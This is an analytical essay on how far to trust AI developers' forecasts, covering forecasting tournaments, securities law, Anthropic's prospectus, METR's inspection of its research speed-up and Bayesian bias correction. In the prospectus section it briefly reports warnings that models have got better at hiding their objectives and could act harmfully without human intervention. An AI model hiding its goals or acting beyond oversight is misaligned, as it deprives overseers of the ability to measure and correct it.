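OpenAI may have been cautious because it had recently been embarrassed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact it had found existing solutions in published papers, and mathematicians and rival developers mocked the claim. Three weeks later the company was predicting only very small discoveries. Being caught exaggerating what AI can do now may therefore make a company more careful when it forecasts what AI will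 do next year.

Developers have also underestimated demand for their products. OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualised.

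Most of these cautious forecasts looked about a year ahead or less, which fits the hypothesis that bias depends on the forecast's horizon. The forecast about 90% of code is the clearest exception.

### Were outside forecasters closer?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for events including progress in AI. Some of the questions have since resolved. One way to score each group's forecasts is by surprise, measured in bits, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened scores log₂(1/p) bits, so 50% scores 1 bit and 25% scores 2 bits.

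| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

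Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four. The medal is the most striking case. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The contest's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its own.

Academics made the same mistake earlier. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on the MATH benchmark. They expected about 50% in 2025, but a Google model reached that score in June 2022. Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's students, thought their forecast was too high and predicted 30%. Wei later worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model.

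Greenblatt read Amodei's forecast about code as giving a 65% chance of success within six months. The forecast failed, an outcome with a 35% chance on that reading, so Amodei's surprise was 1.5 bits. Greenblatt claimed to have beaten this by a little over 1 bit, which implies a forecast of a little over 70% for failure. Greenblatt therefore did better on that question, but Amodei's error was smaller than any the superforecasters made in the table.

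This comparison is unfair because the tournament asked about events almost three years away, while Amodei was forecasting only a few months ahead. Nobody seems to have asked company leaders and outsiders the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel could make such a comparison possible, but many of its questions run to 2030 or later.

On the questions that have resolved, outsiders have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests with clear right answers, particularly in mathematics. Amodei expected AI's share of ordinary work inside a company to grow faster than it did, and Greenblatt, who relied on trends and asked employees what was happening, was more accurate. Outsiders who knew the subject well also did better than those chosen for general forecasting skill. Judging by this record, a developer's date for a benchmark score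 is likely to be more accurate than a superforecaster's.

### Altman on the economy

Sam Altman thinks his own mistake was about the economy. In an August 2026 podcast, he said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" (The Next Web, *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*). He had expected AI to disrupt businesses soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but "the economy just has so much inertia", and people keep buying from the same companies. He also blamed AI developers for not inventing the right product. He said he still does his own email, although his company's agent could do it.

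Altman had said something similar in May. eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* quotes him as "delighted to be wrong" in having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. According to Solakuti, Altman considered OpenAI's technical predictions from around ChatGPT's launch "roughly right" and its social and economic predictions "pretty wrong".

The record gives Altman some support. The technical forecasts in this section have slippage ratios from about 0.4 to a little over 3, while the economic effects he expected soon after 2023 hadn't arrived in 2026. TechSpot reports that about 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but many presumably use them only occasionally.

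Outside forecasters seem to have allowed for slow adoption. *AI Scales Cyberattacks Rapidly, Boosts Startups 1.9x* describes a survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. All four groups expected moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, but they thought it would add only about one percentage point to economic growth. A forecaster can therefore accept a developer's date for a capability and still reject the developer's claims about jobs or growth, since working at an AI company gives little insight into how quickly a bank or a hospital will change how it works.

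Altman's admission isn't free of commercial motives either. It could disappoint investors, and OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June. But the admission could also reassure people who fear losing their jobs to AI. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, found it hard to say whether the AI industry had changed its forecasts or was "just trying to change the narrative". Altman didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought were wrong, or by how much, so nobody can yet check the correction.

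## What changes when a company can be sued or inspected

Nobody can hold Altman to his admission about the economy, because he made it on a podcast and gave no figures. Executives have to be more careful in a document that investors can sue over, or when an outside inspector can check their claims against the company's records, and this should discourage lying. But a company can protect itself by being vague or adding many warnings, neither of which helps a forecaster.

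### What investors can sue over

US law bans fraud in connection with buying or selling shares, and the ban covers interviews as well as formal documents. To win, investors normally have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That is hard with a forecast about 2028, since people can sincerely hold very different views about it.

People who buy shares in a public offering have an easier case. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, or leaves out something that makes it misleading, the company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 in November. If a court found such a mistake in its prospectus, and the shares were worth $63 when investors sued, Anthropic could owe them up to $20 a share, or $19.6 billion in total. It could reduce that by showing that something else had caused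 part of the fall.

In 1995 Congress gave listed companies a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements. Investors can't win a suit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Most courts also protect a forecast without warnings unless investors prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover private companies or initial public offerings, and it doesn't stop the government from suing.

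Even in a prospectus, a forecast that turns out wrong isn't automatically a false statement. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't untrue just because events contradict it, though it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. Courts also dismiss suits over "puffery", optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it, such as a claim to be well positioned for the future.

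| Where an executive makes a forecast | What investors usually have to prove | Main protection for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, private company | The speaker lied or was reckless | Few people own shares, and vague optimism doesn't count |
| Prospectus for a first listing | Something important was false or misleading, even by mistake | Sincere opinions and specific warnings |
| Earnings call, listed company | The speaker knew the forecast was false | Safe harbour, if the warnings are good enough |

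These rules make a vague forecast safer than a precise one. If a company writes in its prospectus that it expects AI to replace human researchers by March 2028, and its internal documents suggest 2030, investors have grounds to sue. If it writes that AI will transform research in the coming years, they probably don't. The second statement is more likely to be true, but a forecaster learns almost nothing from it.

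### Tesla and "AI washing"

In February 2023 shareholders sued Tesla and Musk over four years of statements about self-driving. Tesla had just recalled more than 362,000 cars to fix the software. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suit in September 2024, because some statements were only about Tesla's plans and the shareholders hadn't shown that those about safety were false. Musk had sold about $39 billion of Tesla shares during the period, but the judge didn't accept this as proof that he knew his statements were false.

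Tesla's customers have got further. In August 2025 another federal judge in San Francisco let California drivers who had bought Full Self-Driving sue as a group. They argue that Tesla's cars lacked the sensors needed to drive themselves. A court can decide that without knowing what Musk expected, because the claim is about the cars as Tesla sold them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, has also focused on claims about present capabilities in its cases about "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to pick investments, but it had no such system. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto, which sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants, had claimed to remove the need for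 human order-takers when people still handled most orders. Presto paid no fine. Three months later, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when, they alleged, workers in the Philippines did.

None of these companies got into trouble for naming a date that was too early. A forecaster should therefore trust a company's claims about what its AI does today, especially those investors can sue over, more than its claims about 2028.

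Lawsuits also can't correct sincere optimism. In the earlier example of a capability that arrived 18 months late, investors who found the company's internal estimate might have a case about the 4 months of commercial bias, but not about the 14 months of sincere optimism.

### Publicity before a listing

A company preparing to go public must also limit what it says outside the prospectus. Before filing publicly, it can't promote the offering, and afterwards it must make most written offers through the prospectus. It can keep publishing the factual information it normally gives customers, but for a private company that exemption doesn't cover forecasts. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company listed, and Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus.

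When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing in June, it said little more than that it had filed and hadn't set a price. It cited Rule 135, which allows such bare notices. In the notice for its public filing in October, Anthropic added the stock exchange, the ticker symbol and the addresses of two banks, but made no claims about Claude.

Anthropic could still say a lot within these limits. Days after the June notice, it published *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic admitted that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were unaudited and that Anthropic had just filed to go public.

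An executive who stops giving interviews before a stock-market listing may only be following legal advice, so the silence isn't evidence that progress has slowed. Such advice also makes it harder to test the view that leaders' claims are sales talk, which predicts bolder claims while they are raising money. A listing can raise more money than any private round, but lawyers discourage bold claims just beforehand.

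### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether it is accurate, so the main check on it is the threat of a lawsuit. If that threat makes companies more candid, the prospectus should differ from what Anthropic had said before. Here is how they compare on three subjects.

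| Subject | Earlier statement | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of powerful AI | March 2025, to the US government: late 2026 or early 2027 | AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" |
| Automating its own research | June 2026: it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | 2 November: Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold for AI speeding up research. 10 November: it has met it |
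| Catastrophic risk | Amodei: 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | "Concerns have been raised" that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" |

Anthropic remained enthusiastic about powerful AI in its SEC filing but became less precise. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's opening, where the company predicts bigger changes than those brought by industrialisation, electricity or the internet. The prediction is bold, but "rapidly" could mean three years or fifteen, so it can't be proved wrong in the way a forecast for early 2027 can. A forecaster looking for a date would get more from the policy paper, which carried much less legal risk for Anthropic.

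Anthropic's prospectus described the risk of catastrophe more mildly than Amodei has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and concludes that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The wording supports him, since Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company without stating how likely it thinks a disaster is.

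But Anthropic was blunter than most companies would be. It warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also told investors that its models had got better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they were behaving as intended "may decline". According to Nolan, it said the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

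The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, which list what could go wrong, run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that they cover harm to other people mainly where it might cost Anthropic money. For example, they mention overreliance on AI once and never mention people losing their skills. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". That gives its executives a reason to talk less about danger in interviews, so the prospectus may contain warnings they would no longer volunteer elsewhere.

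### Why companies add warnings

Warnings in a legal document protect the company that gives them, even in a first listing, where the safe harbour doesn't apply, so a forecaster can't assume they are reluctant confessions. In 1993 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by people who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. In the prospectus, the issuers had said they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but they had also explained at length why it might not.

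Suppose adding a warning costs a company $1 million, in lawyers' time and a slight loss of investor confidence, and leaving it out would cost $10 billion in damages if the harm occurred. The company should then warn of any risk with a probability above 1 in 10,000, so a reader can't tell from the warning whether the company thinks the risk is 0.02% or 20%.

A warning is more informative if it is specific and the company revises it. Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November to say it might soon reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible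 that AI is the cause, rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

In the amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously been slow to notice large increases in the speed of its own research, and said that this could happen again, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Eight days later it amended the prospectus a second time. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the new wording, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the second amendment, Anthropic had published a report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, saying that the model probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the report was about a single model and the prospectus was about where the company's research was heading.

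The risk of lawsuits is a plausible reason for the change from "may" to "have". In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that described privacy problems as possible when Google had already found one. If Anthropic believed it had met the threshold and still wrote "may", it would have risked a similar suit.

But the amendment could also attract investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business that will lose to its rivals unless AI improves itself. An investor who accepts that would welcome news that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Each extra dollar on the offer price was worth about $980 million to the sellers. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, writes that the disclosure supported Anthropic's claim to a technical lead and also warned that new safety limits might slow its sales.

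The threat of lawsuits made Anthropic's statements about its research more specific, but it didn't remove the commercial reasons for making them. Outsiders needed someone to look at the company's records to judge whether research had sped up.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

METR, the organisation that popularised time horizons, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in as the company prepared to go public. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It accepted free use of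 Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, but no payment.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance to. METR's conclusions also depend on Anthropic's records being accurate. But METR saw scores for models the public didn't know about, along with the date each became available to most employees, so it could measure progress inside the company instead of relying on launches.

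METR measured the speed-up using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about the choice of models. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

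The unreleased models mattered because a single big improvement can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose the index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 more. Progress that year looks 1.9 times as fast as usual, but the index could rise by only 10 points the next year. A lasting change is more likely if later models also improve quickly, and METR found that the newer internal models were evidence of one.

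Some of the evidence pointed to a smaller speed-up. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later improvement look larger than it was. After considering other evidence too, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

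METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people now tried many more ideas because they no longer had to spend a day or two setting up each one, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, but METR gave this little weight.

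If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have made progress 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times as fast. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, AI alone would have made it 1.24 times as fast, and at 3, 2.6 times. So it is still uncertain whether AI alone has doubled the speed of progress. The threshold requires only that AI could plausibly have caused the doubling, and Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

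### What inspection corrected

The inspection also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's latest risk report described AI as making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. One of the indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

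The public statement was accurate, but a reader might reasonably have guessed 1.5 from it. In this case Anthropic had described its progress too cautiously, whereas critics of sales talk would expect exaggeration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

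The findings surprised some well-informed outsiders too. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

We can't tell whether inspection or the threat of lawsuits did more to make Anthropic revise its prospectus. METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the two amendments. Anthropic had the right to redact it, so the company probably knew the main findings before the first amendment. After publication, any investor could compare the phrase "may imminently meet" with METR's estimate of about two.

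METR had criticised Anthropic before, in a May review (METR, 2026) of a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, partly because of evidence that emerged later, but found that the report didn't support it. The report's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to change the public version. This is some evidence that METR doesn't approve whatever it sees, even though it describes partnerships with AI companies as central to its plans (METR, 2025) and could lose access by being too critical.

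### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It reports that Anthropic's reason was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

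The missing parts include METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasts of 2027, but outsiders can't check how METR reached it. Cotra says the reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI are also missing.

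Anthropic's explanation is plausible. If a company has found a way to improve its models twice as fast, the details would be valuable to every competitor. The UK Parliament's business committee asked about the redactions on 27 November. A week later, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied that the company couldn't share the redacted material even with the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

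Redaction could mislead readers if a company removed only the evidence it disliked. Suppose METR had ten pieces of evidence, six supporting a large speed-up and four a small one. If Anthropic removed three of those four, readers would see six against one. METR's agreement limits this problem, because the evaluators saw all ten pieces and could publish their overall verdict. Readers can therefore trust the estimate of "about twice" more than their own impression of the remaining evidence. But they have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as the evaluators put it.

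### Companies that aren't inspected

US officials have mostly left AI companies to regulate themselves, so for now each company decides whether anyone inspects it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on choosing outside reviewers and on redactions, but Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it.

A company's refusal to be inspected suggests that it has something to hide if every company wants the same result and inspection costs nothing. Suppose they all want to look fast. The fastest company would invite inspectors, and the second fastest would then do the same to avoid being mistaken for a slower one. This would continue until only the slowest company refused, and everyone would know it was the slowest.

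AI developers don't all want the same result, because faster progress pleases investors but worries governments. Suppose five companies have speed-ups of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times. The company at 1 refuses inspection because the result would disappoint investors, and the company at 3 refuses because it fears new regulation. The other three agree. The average is 2 for both groups, so a refusal shouldn't change a forecaster's central estimate. But it should make the forecaster much less certain, because the companies that refuse are at the extremes.

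A company with an ordinary speed-up might also refuse inspection, because it would have to show its most valuable secrets to outsiders and take researchers away from their work to answer questions. The reason for a refusal is easier to guess if the company has worked with the same inspectors before. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 and has since investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If OpenAI refused a study like Anthropic's, it could hardly claim to distrust METR. It would more likely be protecting trade secrets or avoiding a number it didn't want to publish, and outsiders still wouldn't know whether that number was high or low.

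## How to adjust a forecast for a speaker's incentives

Most developer statements are not independently verified, so forecasters have to decide how much to believe. A developer's commercial incentive is a reason to be careful, but knowing about it isn't enough to determine whether a company's "one year" should become two years or ten. Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker with something to gain, and their results lead to some fairly simple arithmetic for adjusting forecasts.

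### What listeners can learn from an interested speaker

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something a listener doesn't. The speaker wants the listener to believe something a little different from the truth, the listener knows this, and the speaker faces no penalty for lying. The paper proves that the speaker will reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

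Suppose outsiders think a capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 60 months. The company knows when it will arrive and wants people to expect it five months sooner. Naming exact dates wouldn't work, because listeners would learn to add five months. But people will believe the company if it chooses between two vague statements. If it says "soon", meaning within 40 months, people expect the capability in 20 months on average. If it says "not soon", meaning in 40 to 60 months, they expect it in 50.

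A company that expects 45 months wants people to think 40. If it says "soon," they will think 20, and if it says "not soon," they will think 50. Since 50 is closer to 40 than 20 is, the company truthfully says "not soon." The boundary between the two statements is at 40 months because a company that expects exactly 40 wants people to think 35, which is halfway between 20 and 50.

If the company wants people to be only two months too optimistic, it can divide the 60 months into four ranges: 0–27, 27–46, 46–57 and 57–60. If it wants them to be 15 months too optimistic, it can't say anything they should believe. Crawford and Sobel found that, in general, listeners learn more when the two sides' interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, and one with exactly opposite interests can reveal nothing.

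In the example, the later ranges are narrower, so "it will take about 58 months" is precise, while "soon" could mean almost anything. A developer that says something will take longer than people think therefore usually deserves more attention than one that says it will come sooner.

Few developers simply want everyone to believe in the earliest possible date, whatever the truth is, because they have to face the same investors again and their recruits will see the unreleased models. The critics' view that developers' forecasts are sales talk fits a company that does want this.

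Lying also usually has consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from speakers who can lie without consequence to speakers who can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can check. A claim made on a podcast is near the first end, and a figure that METR can compare with a company's records is near the second.

### Known and unknown bias

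A speaker's bias does little harm if listeners know its size. If a company always halves its real estimate of how long a capability will take, listeners can double the figure it gives. But if it halves the estimate only on some days, "12 months" could mean either 12 or 24.

*Reporting Bias* (Fischer and Verrecchia, 2000) models how investors adjust for bias in company earnings reports. A manager can bias the report but suffers some personal penalty for doing so, and investors don't know exactly what the manager wants. Investors learn less from the report when the penalty is smaller and when they are less sure of the manager's motives. They also correct less for the average bias, because they are relying less on the report. The manager can expect to gain from being able to bias the report only if investors are uncertain enough about those motives.

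Altman benefits when people believe OpenAI's forecasts. To correct for this, a forecaster needs to know how much it changes what he says and whether the change is the same size each time.

### Updating a probability

A forecaster estimating the probability that a capability will arrive by some date can weigh a developer's statement by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the capability will arrive by then than if it won't.

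Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 30% chance of arriving within two years, and then the developer's chief executive says in an interview that it will. The forecaster thinks the chief executive would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't. In 100 such cases, the claim would be true in 30, and the chief executive would make it in 27 of those. The chief executive would also make it in 42 of the other 70. The forecaster's probability therefore rises to 27/(27 + 42), or about 39%.

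Suppose the company does something expensive, such as signing a huge contract for computing power that would pay off only if the capability arrived. If it would do this 60% of the time when the capability is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't, the probability rises from 30% to 18/(18 + 7) = 72%.

| What the company does | Chance of this if the capability is coming | Chance of this if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
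|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an optimistic forecast in an interview | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Makes no such forecast | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Signs a very expensive contract | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| Makes an optimistic forecast, when companies with strong models tend to keep quiet | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 26% |

When almost every company makes bold forecasts, any one of them is weak evidence. If a company that usually makes them stops, that is a bad sign, unless it has another reason to keep quiet, such as legal advice before a stock-market listing. The last row shows that a bold forecast can even be a bad sign if companies with weak models are the most eager to make one.

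The hardest number to estimate is the chance that the company would have said the same thing if no such capability were coming. One way to estimate it is to look at what developers said beforehand about capabilities that arrived late. People tend to set this number too low when they like the speaker and too high when they don't, so it helps to write down an estimate before hearing the statement.

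### Shifting a date and weighting it

To forecast when a capability will arrive, rather than whether it will, a forecaster can correct the company's predicted date for expected bias and average the result with an independent estimate.

The forecaster's own estimate is 36 months, with a standard deviation of 12, so they are about two-thirds sure that the answer is between 24 and 48. The company says 12 months. Based on the company's past behaviour, the forecaster expects its dates to be 10 months too early, give or take 8. Honest error adds a standard deviation of 6 months.

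The corrected statement is 12 + 10 = 22 months. To decide how much weight it deserves, square the standard deviations to get variances. The forecaster's own estimate has a variance of 12² = 144, and the corrected statement has a variance of 8² + 6² = 100. The statement's weight is

144 / (144 + 100) = 0.59

and the new estimate is

36 + 0.59 × (22 − 36) ≈ 28 months.

A forecaster who treated the company as unbiased would count only the honest error. The weight would be 144/(144 + 36) = 0.8, and the estimate would be 36 + 0.8 × (12 − 36) ≈ 17 months. Ignoring the bias makes the forecast 11 months earlier.

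If the forecaster knew that the company's dates were exactly 10 months too early, the estimate would be about 25 months. If the bias were 10 months, give or take 20, the estimate would be about 33 months, because the forecaster would give the statement a weight of only 0.25. This illustrates Fischer and Verrecchia's result that a forecaster learns less from a statement when its bias is harder to predict.

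The method also works when the forecaster can't tell which way the company is biased. Suppose the expected bias is zero, give or take 15 months. The statement then gets a weight of 0.36 and the estimate is about 27 months, nearly the same as with the 10-month correction. Not knowing the direction of the bias is a reason to give the statement less weight instead of taking its date at face value.

Adding a fixed number of months to a company's predicted dates works only for predictions that look about equally far ahead. A company that is 10 months too early about something a year or two away will probably be years too early about something a decade away. For distant dates, it is better to multiply the predicted time remaining by a correction factor.

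### Using the speaker's record

The obvious adjustment is to multiply the speaker's stated timeline by their typical slippage ratio. Promises that are still unmet are hard to account for, but leaving them out would limit the record to promises that were eventually met.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They know only that those patients will live at least as long as they have so far. Survival analysis is the set of methods for using this information, and the best-known one, the Kaplan–Meier method, is easy to do by hand.

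Suppose a company has made six promises. It has kept three, at ratios of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.5. The other three are unmet, with ratios of at least 1.3, 2.0 and 3.0 so far. These numbers are illustrative too.

- At a ratio of 1.1, one of the six promises comes true, which leaves 5/6 = 83% outstanding.
- At 1.5, we know of only four promises that lasted this long, because we can't yet say what happens to the one at 1.3. One of the four comes true, which leaves 83% × 3/4 = 63%.
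- At 2.5, two promises lasted this long and one comes true, which leaves 63% × 1/2 = 31%.

The share of promises still outstanding first drops below half at a ratio of 2.5, so that is the median ratio of actual to promised time. Using only the three kept promises gives a median of 1.5. If the company now promises something in 12 months, the forecaster should expect it in about 30 months instead of 18.

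The method assumes that unmet promises will eventually come true at about the same rate as the others, so it is too generous to a company that has quietly abandoned some of its promises, as Ford did with its self-driving cars. The record should also include promises that aren't due yet, because counting early successes while leaving these out makes the speaker look too cautious. For example, OpenAI's target of a full AI researcher by March 2028 has a ratio of at least 0.46 so far.

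AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows how much unsettled predictions can affect a success rate. In September it was tracking 11 well-known predictions, of which five had settled. Only one of the five had come true, the gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad, so the success rate was 20%. That rate excluded the six open predictions, although the site rated three of them as on track. If those three come true and nothing else settles, the rate will rise to 50%. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably wrong more often than quiet ones.

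Most speakers in AI have too few settled forecasts for a reliable ratio, and one borrowed from another industry can be badly wrong. Musk's self-driving forecasts, for example, often had ratios of about 4. Applying that ratio to Altman's 11-month target for an AI research intern would have moved the forecast to June 2029. OpenAI declared the target met in September 2026, and it looks likely to meet even a stricter definition in 2027. It is safer to borrow a ratio from other AI developers making similar kinds of forecast, and to rely more on the speaker's own record as it grows.

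### Which way the bias probably runs

The evidence on AI developers and other companies suggests the following about the direction of the bias. "Early" means the company probably names dates that are too soon.

| What to look at | Situation | Likely bias | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Monthly subscriptions | Slightly early | Subscribers will get the new model anyway, so announcing it loses few sales |
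| Revenue | Multi-year spending commitments | Early | Buyers want to hear that future models will be good |
| Revenue | Customers who build costly software around today's model | Late, or silent | Osborne effect |
| Revenue | Private fundraising | Early | A closer payoff raises the price of the shares |
| Audience | Shareholders who can sue or will soon check | Cautious, or vague | Earnings guidance and Anthropic's prospectus |
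| Audience | Governments | Early when asking for help, muted when expecting rules | A few cases |
| Audience | Competitors | Silent | What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 and o1 |
| Horizon | A few months | Cautious, if a miss would hurt | Earnings guidance and some AI forecasts |
| Horizon | Several years | Early | SPAC projections and start-ups' forecasts |

A single statement often fits several rows with conflicting biases. For example, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the company's research speed-up too cautiously. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which normally makes a company bolder, but governments and competitors were also reading the report. In such cases, the forecaster should assume a wide range of possible biases, as in the example where the direction of the bias was unknown.

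### Rewriting a vague statement

None of these methods works on a statement that can't turn out to be wrong. The ledger marks as missed Altman's prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. A defender could reply that many programmers were using coding agents by the end of that year. Someone could have prevented this argument by rewriting the prediction beforehand, using questions like these (the answers are invented).

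| Question | Answer for "agents join the workforce in 2025" |
|---|---|
| Which systems count? | Any AI agent on sale to US companies |
| What must it do? | Deal with customer-support requests from start to finish |
| How much help can it have? | No person steps in |
| How reliable must it be? | It resolves at least half of the requests it receives |
| How widely must people use it? | At least 1,000 companies are paying for it |
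| By when? | 31 December 2025 |
| How confident is the speaker? | 70% |
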